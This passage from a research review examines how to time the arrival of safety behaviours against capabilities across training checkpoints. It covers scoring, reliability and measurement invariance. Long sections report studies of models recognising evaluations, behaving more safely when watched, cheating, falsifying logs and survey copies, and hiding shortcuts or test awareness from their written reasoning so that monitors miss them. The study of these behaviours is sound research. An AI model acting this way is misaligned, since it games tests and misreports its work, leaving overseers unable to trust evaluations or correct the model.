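Some jumps remained under smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed checkpoints of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, all three stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability of the correct answer showed the same turning point. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, started to improve before the loss reached that level. But a model can improve its Brier score without answering more questions correctly, by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

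Automatic tests for jumps can miss large ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used divides the total rise by a typical step between neighbouring models, which gives 85/10 = 8.5. That is below their threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

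Later work looked at differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the upper part of a small Qwen model to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or above. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so it was not created by scoring answers as right or wrong. They argue that the probability of a run succeeding changes smoothly as models grow, although a single run at each size can show a sudden leap.

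*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that some abilities appear abruptly within a run. It used the repeated Pythia runs described earlier. In a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, the probability the model gave the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the missing performance. The timing of the jump varied between runs of the same model size, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

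An average can also hide real jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a model goes through many abrupt changes at different times, which add up to a smooth loss curve. Similarly, if a model suddenly went from refusing almost no weapons requests to refusing almost all of them, then did the same for fraud and later for malware, its overall refusal rate might climb steadily. It is therefore worth plotting step-level scores and separate categories in a checkpoint study before deciding whether a behaviour arrived suddenly or gradually.

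### The reliability of a gap

Even if capability and safety were in the same units, the difference between them would usually be noisier than either score. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. If capability scores *x* and safety scores *y* have equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

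*r*D = ((*r*xx + *r*yy)/2 − *r*xy) / (1 − *r*xy)

where *r*xx and *r*yy are the reliabilities of the two tests and *r*xy is the correlation between their scores. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, this gives (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. So half of the variation in the gap is error, although each test on its own is reasonably good.

The difference between a capability score and a safety score can be less reliable than either score, because subtraction removes what the two share but keeps the errors of both. If each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error, and their correlation is 0.6, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2(0.6) = 0.8. Error makes up 0.4 of that, so the reliability is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.75, the reliability would drop to 0.2, and correlations within a single training run are often high.

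Low reliability means that the gap is a poor basis for ranking checkpoints or models, which matters to anyone hoping to predict harmful behaviour from it. The average gap can still be accurate. If every model had the same true gap, reliability would be zero however precisely researchers measured the gap.

Longer tests make the gap more reliable. With ten times as many comparable items, the error variance in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the reliability of the gap would rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

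Unequal variances are harder to deal with. *Mind the gap* warns that if one score varies much more than the other, their difference no longer reflects the imbalance between them. Suppose capability and refusal are uncorrelated across checkpoints, with standard deviations of 20 points and 3 points. The gap then has a correlation of 0.99 with capability, so a study of the "safety gap" would mostly measure capability.

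### Standardising the scores

When tests have unequal variances, researchers usually standardise the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both need to be calculated from all checkpoints pooled together, because standardising separately at each checkpoint would set every average to zero and erase the growth being studied.

Pooling the checkpoints preserves the growth in scores, but the results then depend on which checkpoints are included. Suppose a study has three post-training checkpoints, with capability scores of 60%, 70% and 80% and refusal scores of 90%, 92% and 97%. At the middle checkpoint, capability is exactly average and refusal is 0.34 standard deviations below average, so safety seems to be behind. If the study adds three pretraining checkpoints with capability scores of 20%, 40% and 50% and refusal scores of 0%, capability at that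 same checkpoint becomes 0.85 standard deviations above average and refusal 0.98 above. Safety now seems to be ahead, even though the model's answers at that checkpoint are the same.

It is safer to take the average and standard deviation from a fixed set of finished models from other runs. One unit is then the typical spread among those models, which is stable. But this doesn't make a unit of capability equal to a unit of safety, because the spread in refusal partly reflects how much effort different developers put into refusal. Standardising also stretches the whole scale evenly, so it doesn't fix ceilings, floors or the ten-step problem.

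### Estimating ability with item response theory

Item response theory, the source of the earlier formula for passing a test item, estimates a model's ability from which items it passes as well as how many. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to pretraining checkpoints. They used the results of 102 other pretrained models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks. They then tested the checkpoints of six models, choosing each new item to be as informative as possible for the ability estimated so far. Under this formula, the information in an item is

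*I* = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

where *a* is its discrimination and *p* the chance that the model will pass it. Information is highest when *p* is 50%, so weak checkpoints get easy items and strong ones get hard items.

This helps when accuracy nears a benchmark's ceiling. Over the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fluctuated without a clear trend, but its estimated ability kept rising. The method also mostly avoids mislabelled questions, where a wrong answer is marked as correct, because they do little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. In samples of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and the adaptive method included 0.01.

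Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each benchmark, so an ability of 1 on mathematics is not the same amount as an ability of 1 on common sense. They had earlier tried a single scale for everything. Amber-6.7B, an open model, gets worse during pretraining at TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yet its estimated ability on the shared scale rose, because the method gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. A combined scale for coding and refusal could hide a safety problem in the same way, because items that improve with everything else would count most.

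The method also depends on the models used to estimate item difficulties. Hofmann and colleagues excluded post-trained models because they were studying pretraining, but a refusal scale would need many of them. Items that no reference model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale cannot tell apart checkpoints that are better than every reference model.

Loftus's argument also applies to item response theory, which treats equal steps in ability *θ* as equal amounts. A model that used e^*θ* instead, with the item formula adjusted to match, would predict exactly the same answers. But rises from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, which are equal in *θ*, become rises of 1.7 and 12.7 in e^*θ*. The data can't show which scale is right, so the claim that "safety gained less ability than capability did" depends on the chosen scale.

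### Timing the arrival

Times to criterion avoid most of these problems, because rescaling a test doesn't change the checkpoint at which the model reaches a given score, such as 95%. The criterion has to be a particular score, because nine-tenths of the final level, an end point considered earlier, depends on the scale. If the refusal rate ends at 97%, nine-tenths of that is 87.3%, but nine-tenths of its log-odds corresponds to 95.8%.

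The date at which a skill appears needs a margin of error. Baherwani and colleagues used the midpoint between the first checkpoint that had the skill and the one before it. They found the first checkpoint quickly by repeatedly halving the search range, which works only if a skill never disappears once it has appeared. They verified this for their tasks, but safety behaviours can fade, so a study of refusal also has to test checkpoints after refusal first appears.

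To calculate an interval for the lag, researchers can resample the test items with replacement a few thousand times and find both dates again each time. The middle 95% of the resulting lags is an approximate confidence interval. If both tests use the same scenarios, each resample should include the same scenarios for both. A behaviour that has not arrived by the last checkpoint counts as "later than the end of the run", because leaving those cases out would make the behaviour seem to arrive earlier than it does. With several runs, reporting the median date is better than averaging only the runs in which the behaviour arrived.

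A date is less certain when the score rises slowly, because the error in the date is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope of the curve near the crossing. If capability rises by half a point for each 1% of training and refusal rises by 10 points, an error of 1 point in each score shifts the capability date by 2% of the run and the refusal date by only 0.1%. Almost all the uncertainty in the lag then comes from the capability date.

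The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test items, but not from the choice of pass mark. It is best to set a range of reasonable pass marks for each test in advance. If capability reaches its pass mark first under every combination, the order doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

### Noise between checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate as the weights change from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that, for models with about a billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points in the last 30 checkpoints. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints, divided by their average. To compare this noise with the variation between runs, they trained ten models with different starting weights and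 ten with the data in different orders. Noise was closely related to the variation between runs, with an *R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A developer can therefore identify noisy tests from a single run, although this does not show how much the lag would vary if the run were repeated.

Dividing the standard deviation by the average makes the noise in a safety score depend on how the score is expressed. A refusal rate of 97% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a relative noise of about 1%, but the same results expressed as a compliance rate of 3% have a relative noise of 33%. Keeping the standard deviation in points is simpler for timing. The noise estimate should also include checkpoints near the crossing, since scores are probably steadier at the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

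Noise can create a lag when a behaviour must stay above its criterion to count as having arrived. Suppose refusal settles at a true level of 96%, the criterion is 95%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Each later checkpoint then has a 16% chance of falling below the criterion through noise alone. Over ten checkpoints with independent noise, the chance of at least one fall is 82%, and each fall moves the arrival date later. A capability that climbs well past its own criterion will not have this problem. One solution is to count a fall only if it is larger than noise can explain or lasts for several checkpoints, and to fix that rule before testing.

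Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise, and Heineman and colleagues found that it usually improved predictions about which of two partly trained models would score higher at the end of training. But it can distort dates. When a score rises steadily, the average of a checkpoint and the four before it is two checkpoints behind. If the pretraining checkpoints are 5% of the run apart and the post-training ones 0.5% apart, this delays the capability date by 10% of the run and the refusal date by 1%, so the measured lag is 9 percentage points too short. An average centred on each checkpoint avoids most of the delay.

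Another way to reduce noise is to score the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread between models to the noise within a run. On the coding test MBPP, this change in scoring raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8. The method is harder to apply to refusal, because an acceptable refusal can be worded in many ways.

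### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Loftus assumed that one relationship connected all the scores in an experiment to the underlying quantity. A capability test and a safety test each have their own unknown relationship, so a sound conclusion must hold under any separate order-preserving change to each test's scores. This stricter condition rules out some crossovers. For example, if refusal rises from 60% to 70% while capability rises from 40% to 80%, the lines cross on the graph, but stretching either scale can move or remove the crossing.

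| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Capability rose between two checkpoints | Yes |
| Capability rose while refusal fell | Yes |
| Refusal fell and later returned to its earlier level | Yes |
| Capability reached its fixed criterion before refusal reached its own | Yes |
| Refusal had not reached its fixed criterion by the end of the run | Yes |
| Refusal was at a lower level than capability | No |
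| Refusal overtook capability | No |
| Refusal grew more slowly than capability | No |
| The gap between them widened | No |

No common scale is therefore needed to test whether safety behaviours arrive late, dip temporarily or fall short at the end of the run. Testing whether safety is growing more slowly than capability does require a common scale, and someone has to justify it. Claims about level can be tested only in the form given earlier, with a separate standard for each test.

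This protection applies only to changes in the final score. Changing how each item is scored can still reverse the order of two checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A has a 60% chance of refusing each of two harmful requests, while checkpoint B has a 99% chance of refusing one and a 40% chance of refusing the other. If a request counts as refused when the chance of refusal is above 50%, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. If the score is the average chance of refusal, A scores 60% and B about 70%. The plan should therefore include the rule for scoring each item as well as the criterion.

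## Checking that a score means the same thing at every checkpoint

Conclusions that hold when the scale changes still assume that the test works in the same way throughout training. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at one checkpoint because it has learned to refuse them, and 95% at a later one partly because it has learned to recognise tests. The scores are equal, but the second is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a real user. The test lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires a test to measure the same thing in the same way at every age or, for models, at every checkpoint.

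### Levels of invariance

Consider a questionnaire that measures impulsivity at ages 12 and 17. One item is "I spend money as soon as I get it", which people rate from 1 to 5. The usual statistical model for a rating *x* is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

where *η* is the person's impulsivity, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, *τ* (the intercept) is the expected answer when *η* is zero, and *ε* is random error. Invariance comes in levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

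| Level | What must be the same at both ages | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | The general structure of the trait |
| Metric | Also the loadings *λ* | How the trait relates to other things, such as school grades |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts *τ* | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the error *ε* | The spread of the raw scores |

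The spending item could fail at two of these levels. Few twelve-year-olds have much money, so their answers may barely distinguish impulsive children from careful ones, which would give the item a lower loading at 12 than at 17. Or the loading may stay the same while everyone's answers rise once they have a wage to spend. Suppose *λ* is 1 at both ages but *τ* rises from 1.0 to 1.8. If average impulsivity falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the average rating still rises from 2.0 to 2.4, which would wrongly suggest that the teenagers had become more impulsive.

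Claiming that refusal reached its criterion at a certain checkpoint requires something like scalar invariance, which means that the same tendency to refuse would produce the same average score at every checkpoint. Psychologists test for scalar invariance by fitting a measurement model to data from hundreds of people at each age. A checkpoint is more like a single person, so researchers need other checks.

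### Questionnaires and tasks

Two measures can share a name and still measure different things. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined results from 282 samples to see whether measures of self-control agreed. Self-report questionnaires correlated at only about 0.10 with laboratory tasks of executive function, such as holding back a response. The tasks correlated with one another at only about 0.15.

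Measurement error explains some of this. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the task 0.5, a correlation of 0.10 between the scores implies a correlation of 0.10/√(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.15, between the underlying traits, which is still very low. Questionnaires cover months of ordinary life, while tasks record a few minutes of effort in a quiet room. People also tend to judge themselves against others their age, so a boy who calls himself careful at both 13 and 18 may have changed a great deal along with his classmates. A maturity gap that appears in questionnaires may therefore be absent from tasks.

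A language model may not act the way it says it would. This matters most if a study changes method partway through a training run. Early checkpoints often cannot complete a long task, so researchers may ask them what they would do and run agent tests only on later checkpoints. Any change in restraint at the switch could then come from the change of method.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple probes of Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from those in real use. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests, which suggests that those tests already looked artificial. If this recognition grows during training and affects behaviour, a safety score can rise without any change in how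 the model treats real users.

In May 2026, Goodfire and AISI published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by Aranguri and Bloom. They used a language model to find answers where the model being tested had considered, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, that it might be under test. Around 3% to 6% of answers fit this description, and in those answers the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The share of such answers roughly doubled between OLMo 3 32B Think and its successor, OLMo 3.1, which had the same training data and about three more weeks of RL.

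These figures imply a small effect on the overall score. Even if 6% of answers mention a test and the refusal rate among those answers rises by 18 points, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. That could move a model across a criterion it was already close to, but could not produce a large lag. The effect would be bigger if models also recognised tests without mentioning them.

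#### The rise and fall of awareness in OLMo 3

In a June 2026 follow-up, Bharadwaj and Kirk traced these mentions through the training of OLMo 3. They used the same 444 prompts at each checkpoint, with 100 from each of four safety benchmarks (FORTRESS, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA) and 44 from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and had a judge model read the reasoning traces, using the instructions from the Goodfire and AISI study.

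The model showed negligible awareness of being tested during pretraining, with about 1.2% of reasoning traces mentioning a test at the last of five checkpoints. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a trace in the expected format rose from 0% to 68%. A checkpoint that cannot write a reasoning trace cannot mention a test in one, so a low rate early on is weak evidence that the model did not recognise tests.

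The rate was already much higher at the first SFT checkpoint, declined slightly over the rest of SFT, and was far lower at the only available DPO checkpoint. It then rose across ten RL checkpoints, by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on FORTRESS. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, summarises the stages the same way. The FORTRESS prompts, which are the most realistic and detailed, drew the fewest mentions of testing, while bare harmful requests drew many more.

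Eight answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so each point on the graph for a single benchmark gave only about as much information as 200 independent answers. A rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the large changes between stages, but small changes between neighbouring RL checkpoints may be noise.

#### Disputes over the judge and the cause

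According to a note that a reader found in the study's code repository, the researchers had used different judge models for different stages because the first had become unavailable. If so, a change of judge might have caused part of the jump between pretraining and SFT. One of the researchers replied that the note described an older draft and that the published results used a single judge, GPT-5 mini, for every stage. This answers the objection, but a single judge could still be more accurate on some checkpoints' writing than on others'.

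Another reader questioned what the judge was counting. In some of the flagged traces, the model wrote that a user might be testing the AI's boundaries. Suspecting a trick is sensible caution, and the model could be just as cautious in real use. Only a model that thinks nothing real is at stake has a reason to behave differently outside the test.

The cause of the pattern is also unclear. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the SFT and DPO training answers for 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both datasets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers, and 21% of them mentioned testing, so SFT probably taught the model to do the same. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned testing. The researchers suggested that DPO lowered the rate because its preferred answers mentioned testing less often than the SFT answers did.

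A commenter objected that DPO does not work this way, because it learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair. If mentions of a test were independent within pairs, about 7.9% of pairs (0.08 × 0.984) would have one only in the preferred answer, and about 1.5% (0.92 × 0.016) only in the rejected answer. The first case would be about five times as common as the second, so DPO should have encouraged mentions. The objection seems right, at least for this simplified case. The fall may have come from another feature of the preferred answers that happens to go with fewer mentions, but nobody has shown which. The RL increase is even harder to trace, because the developer did not release the answers that the model produced during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which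 might help where developers keep those answers.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Prompts that make a model suspect a test may also be ones it would refuse anyway. To control for this, Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same FORTRESS question with and without a mention of testing. The difference in refusal rates seemed to grow during RL, but it varied a lot between checkpoints, and there was no clear pattern in SFT.

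Experiments that edit a model's reasoning have given conflicting results. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentions of testing made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on FORTRESS. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such mentions into the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and found that the answers changed little when the models continued from the edited text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes both results, along with earlier work by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert rule-breaking. The effect evidently depends on the model and the behaviour.

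Models that recognise a test may also comply more readily with harmful requests if they think there are no real consequences, according to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates traces in which the model thinks its ability to follow instructions is being tested from those in which it thinks its limits are being tested. In that paper, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate on FORTRESS was 24 to 46 points higher in the first case. This is a correlation, but it shows why the overall rate of test awareness can stay level while its effect on refusal changes.

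Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested how an agent's belief about the purpose of a test affects its score. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and compared tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A safety test can therefore underestimate or overestimate how safely a model behaves, and the error may change during training as the model gets better at guessing the test's purpose.

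An informal experiment with two Claude releases suggests how much this could distort a comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
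| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one without the sentence and 46 points less with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it compares two releases, rather than two checkpoints, on a single task. But it is a clear example of failed invariance, because the same sentence had a large effect on one model and almost none on the other.

#### Awareness during capability training

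*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI in March 2026, reports a similar rise during part of the RL that produced the o3 model, before any safety training. On tests developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, the share of samples in which the model showed explicit awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

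A broader habit, called metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given, such as whether a hidden check will run after it submits its code. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In one environment, the model answers a survey privately and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. This tests whether the copy is honest. The model reasoned about oversight more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions was high throughout and fluctuated with no significant net change.

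The flat line may mean that awareness had no effect on this behaviour. It may also mean that two changes cancelled out, with the model becoming more inclined to falsify the copy but also more cautious when it suspected a check. Only a version of the test that the model does not recognise could distinguish these explanations.

Later training made the results harder to interpret. Between the end of this RL and the released model, metagaming in a task about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. In a task where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

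The measure of awareness was also hard to keep consistent across checkpoints, because the model's wording changed. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in RL, but later became more common and more often referred to outside oversight. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. A judge that looked for words like "test" and "evaluation" would have missed more and more cases of awareness as training went on.

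### When the reasoning stops matching the behaviour

Most of this evidence depends on what models write, which can change separately from what they do. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use, then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing was left. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The habit was harmless and artificial, but the result shows that removing mentions of testing does not always remove the behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) extends the approach beyond coding, using a model trained to keep its awareness of being tested out of its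 reasoning but still signal it through a marker that researchers can check.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, a production model, reports that in about 0.1% of RL episodes the model's written reasoning contained speculation about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. A tool for interpreting the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. The figures measure slightly different things, since awareness of a grader is often harmless, and the tool may make mistakes. Even so, the written reasoning probably showed only a small part of the model's awareness of graders.

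Google found that training can widen this gap by accident. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; see also Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

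These numbers allow an estimate of what a monitor would have seen. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the first checkpoint and 26% more, or 126, at the last. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the first checkpoint and about 80 at the last. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would report a 10% improvement, and someone who counted the relevant words would report a 61% improvement, although the behaviour had got worse. The estimate is rough because it treats suspicious features of a solution as confirmed shortcuts.

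Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the fall.

Other training runs have had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error with Opus 4.6 involved far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training. Exposure doesn't prove that the reasoning changed, but if it happens in only part of a run, traces from before and after may not be comparable, so researchers comparing checkpoints need to know when it happened.

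### When developers train until the tests pass

Developers often test snapshots of a model during training and use the results to decide what to do next. In May 2025, Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in the system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the process it described could not offer much reassurance, because if a company tests many snapshots, adjusts the training in response and releases one only once it passes enough tests, the released model is certain to have passed them.

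nostalgebraist described two kinds of model that could get through. One is deceptive, recognises the tests and behaves well until its release. The other has learned to avoid bad behaviour in the particular cases that the tests cover and behaves badly in similar cases elsewhere. A footnote added a third possibility, that the released snapshot was simply lucky.

When a developer tests many snapshots, one can easily pass by luck. Suppose 20 snapshots all have a true refusal rate of 93%, and the developer tests each on 500 new prompts with a pass mark of 95%. Each snapshot has about a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is more than half. A snapshot that passed would still score 93% on average on another set of new prompts.

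A co-author of the assessment replied that this was a poor description of how Anthropic had worked. The team had relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, instead of a fixed set of tests. It had also left some problems unpatched, such as the model's resort to blackmail in certain test scenarios. The team did not understand the cause and considered training on similar scenarios an unacceptably narrow fix. The co-author agreed that the description fitted some ordinary behaviours, including refusal, and that searching until nothing bad turns up would eventually raise the same concern. The co-author added that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that Anthropic's case for release rested on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

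This reply is fairly convincing about blackmail, but the concession about refusal matters more for a checkpoint study, because refusal is the easiest safety behaviour to time. A second co-author said that the team had examined early versions of the model as well as the final one, and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage. This supports testing snapshots, though the argument is stronger for early checkpoints, which are worse at recognising tests, than for late ones.

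Selection can shift the measured lag in either direction. If a developer trains on material resembling the refusal test, refusal will reach its criterion on that test before it does in general, and the measured lag will be too short. If a developer instead stops training as soon as the model passes the refusal test, refusal will always reach its criterion at the end of the run, so capability will nearly always seem to have come first.

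Tests can also leak through descriptions of them, even if no one trains on the test questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned being tested. Real descriptions of benchmarks are common on the web, so a later stage of training may include some that an earlier stage did not.

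### Checks on a checkpoint study

#### Realistic and artificial versions

Researchers can write two versions of each item, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use, and calculate the lag separately for each. In the realistic version, the request might arrive in the middle of useful work, through the same software that customers use, in a folder full of irrelevant files. Suppose capability reaches its criterion 40% of the way through training in both versions, while refusal reaches its criterion at 84% in the benchmark version and 92% in the realistic one. The lag is then 44 percentage points of training in the benchmark version and 52 in the realistic version, which is the better guide to risk.

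Longer and messier prompts are also harder to understand, so the capability items and the harmless requests need both versions too. If a checkpoint does worse on everything in the realistic setting, difficulty is the likelier explanation. If its answers to harmless requests stay the same and it only refuses harmful ones less often, recognition of the test is the likelier explanation.

A model may recognise that a version is a test even when it seems realistic to people. AISI found that, when asked, Claude Opus 4.8 could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy and Opus 4.7 with 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers should ask each checkpoint the same question about their own items, in a separate conversation, and look for a rise in accuracy during the run. Following Hsu and Arnesen, they could also ask each checkpoint what the test is for.

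#### One fixed judge

The same judge model should score every checkpoint. An open model is preferable because the researchers can keep its weights, while a commercial model may be withdrawn halfway through. They should save every checkpoint's answers so that they can rescore the whole series if they have to change judges.

Even a fixed judge can make different mistakes at different checkpoints. Let *p* be the true rate of some behaviour, *s* the share of real cases that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is

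*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a model mentions tests in 10% of its answers at every checkpoint, and the judge's false-alarm rate *f* is 1%. If the judge catches 90% of the mentions early on but only 50% later, because the model has started writing "watchers" instead of "evaluators", the reported rate falls from 9.9% to 5.9%. False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. With the same *f*, the judge would report 1% for a checkpoint that never mentioned tests, which is close to the 1.2% that Bharadwaj and Kirk found at the end of pretraining.

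People can estimate *s* and *f* by reading a random sample of answers from each stage, including answers that the judge did not flag. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, the correction gives 10% for both checkpoints. It becomes unreliable if *s* is close to *f*, because the judge is then hardly better than chance.

#### Anchor items

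Anchor items are questions that researchers have good reason to think work the same way at every age or checkpoint. Researchers use them to check the other questions. In item response theory, the log-odds of passing an item are *a*(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is ability, *a* is the item's discrimination and *b* is its difficulty. If only ability changes between two checkpoints, the log-odds should change by the same amount for all items with the same discrimination.

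Suppose a checkpoint refuses each of two harmful requests, an anchor and one other, 60% of the time. The next checkpoint refuses the anchor 80% of the time and the other request 97% of the time. The log-odds of refusal rose by 0.98 for the anchor and 3.07 for the other request, so something besides a general tendency to refuse has probably changed. The model may have seen the other request in training, or it may have begun to recognise the wording as a test.

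Good anchors for refusal might come from real conversations that the developer has never published or used for training. Researchers should choose them before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a few items that move together in any large set. But if the model recognises every item as a test, including the anchors, and becomes more cautious on all of them, their log-odds may rise together and the check will not detect the problem. The realistic versions protect better against this.

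#### Tests kept from the training team

The last check is a set of tests that nobody uses to guide training. A separate group should write them, and the people who choose data, adjust rewards or select snapshots should not see the items or the scores until the run ends. nostalgebraist suggested a weaker version, in which developers get feedback from some tests much less often than from others. This is more practical for a company that has to fix the problems it finds, but each round of feedback makes the test less independent.

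After the run, the group can test every saved checkpoint, including the ones the developer rejected. If refusal passes its criterion on the developer's tests at 85% of training but on the held-back tests only at 93%, the model probably learned something specific to the tests used to guide training. The gap may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets, so it helps to draw both at random from one pool of items before training begins. A random split will not reveal a weakness that the whole pool shares, so the held-back set also needs some items written later by people who have not seen the pool.

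## What studies of training checkpoints have found

No published study seems to have plotted refusal, honesty or restraint alongside a capability over a whole training run. The evidence comes from studies of separate training stages, which used different models and tests, and few included the checks described above. They still suggest a rough order for refusal. Models start to distinguish harmful from harmless text during pretraining, reliable refusal mostly appears during SFT, and preference optimisation can then weaken it.

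### Recognising harm during pretraining

To refuse the right requests, a model needs internal information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can use probes to look for it long before developers train the model to refuse.

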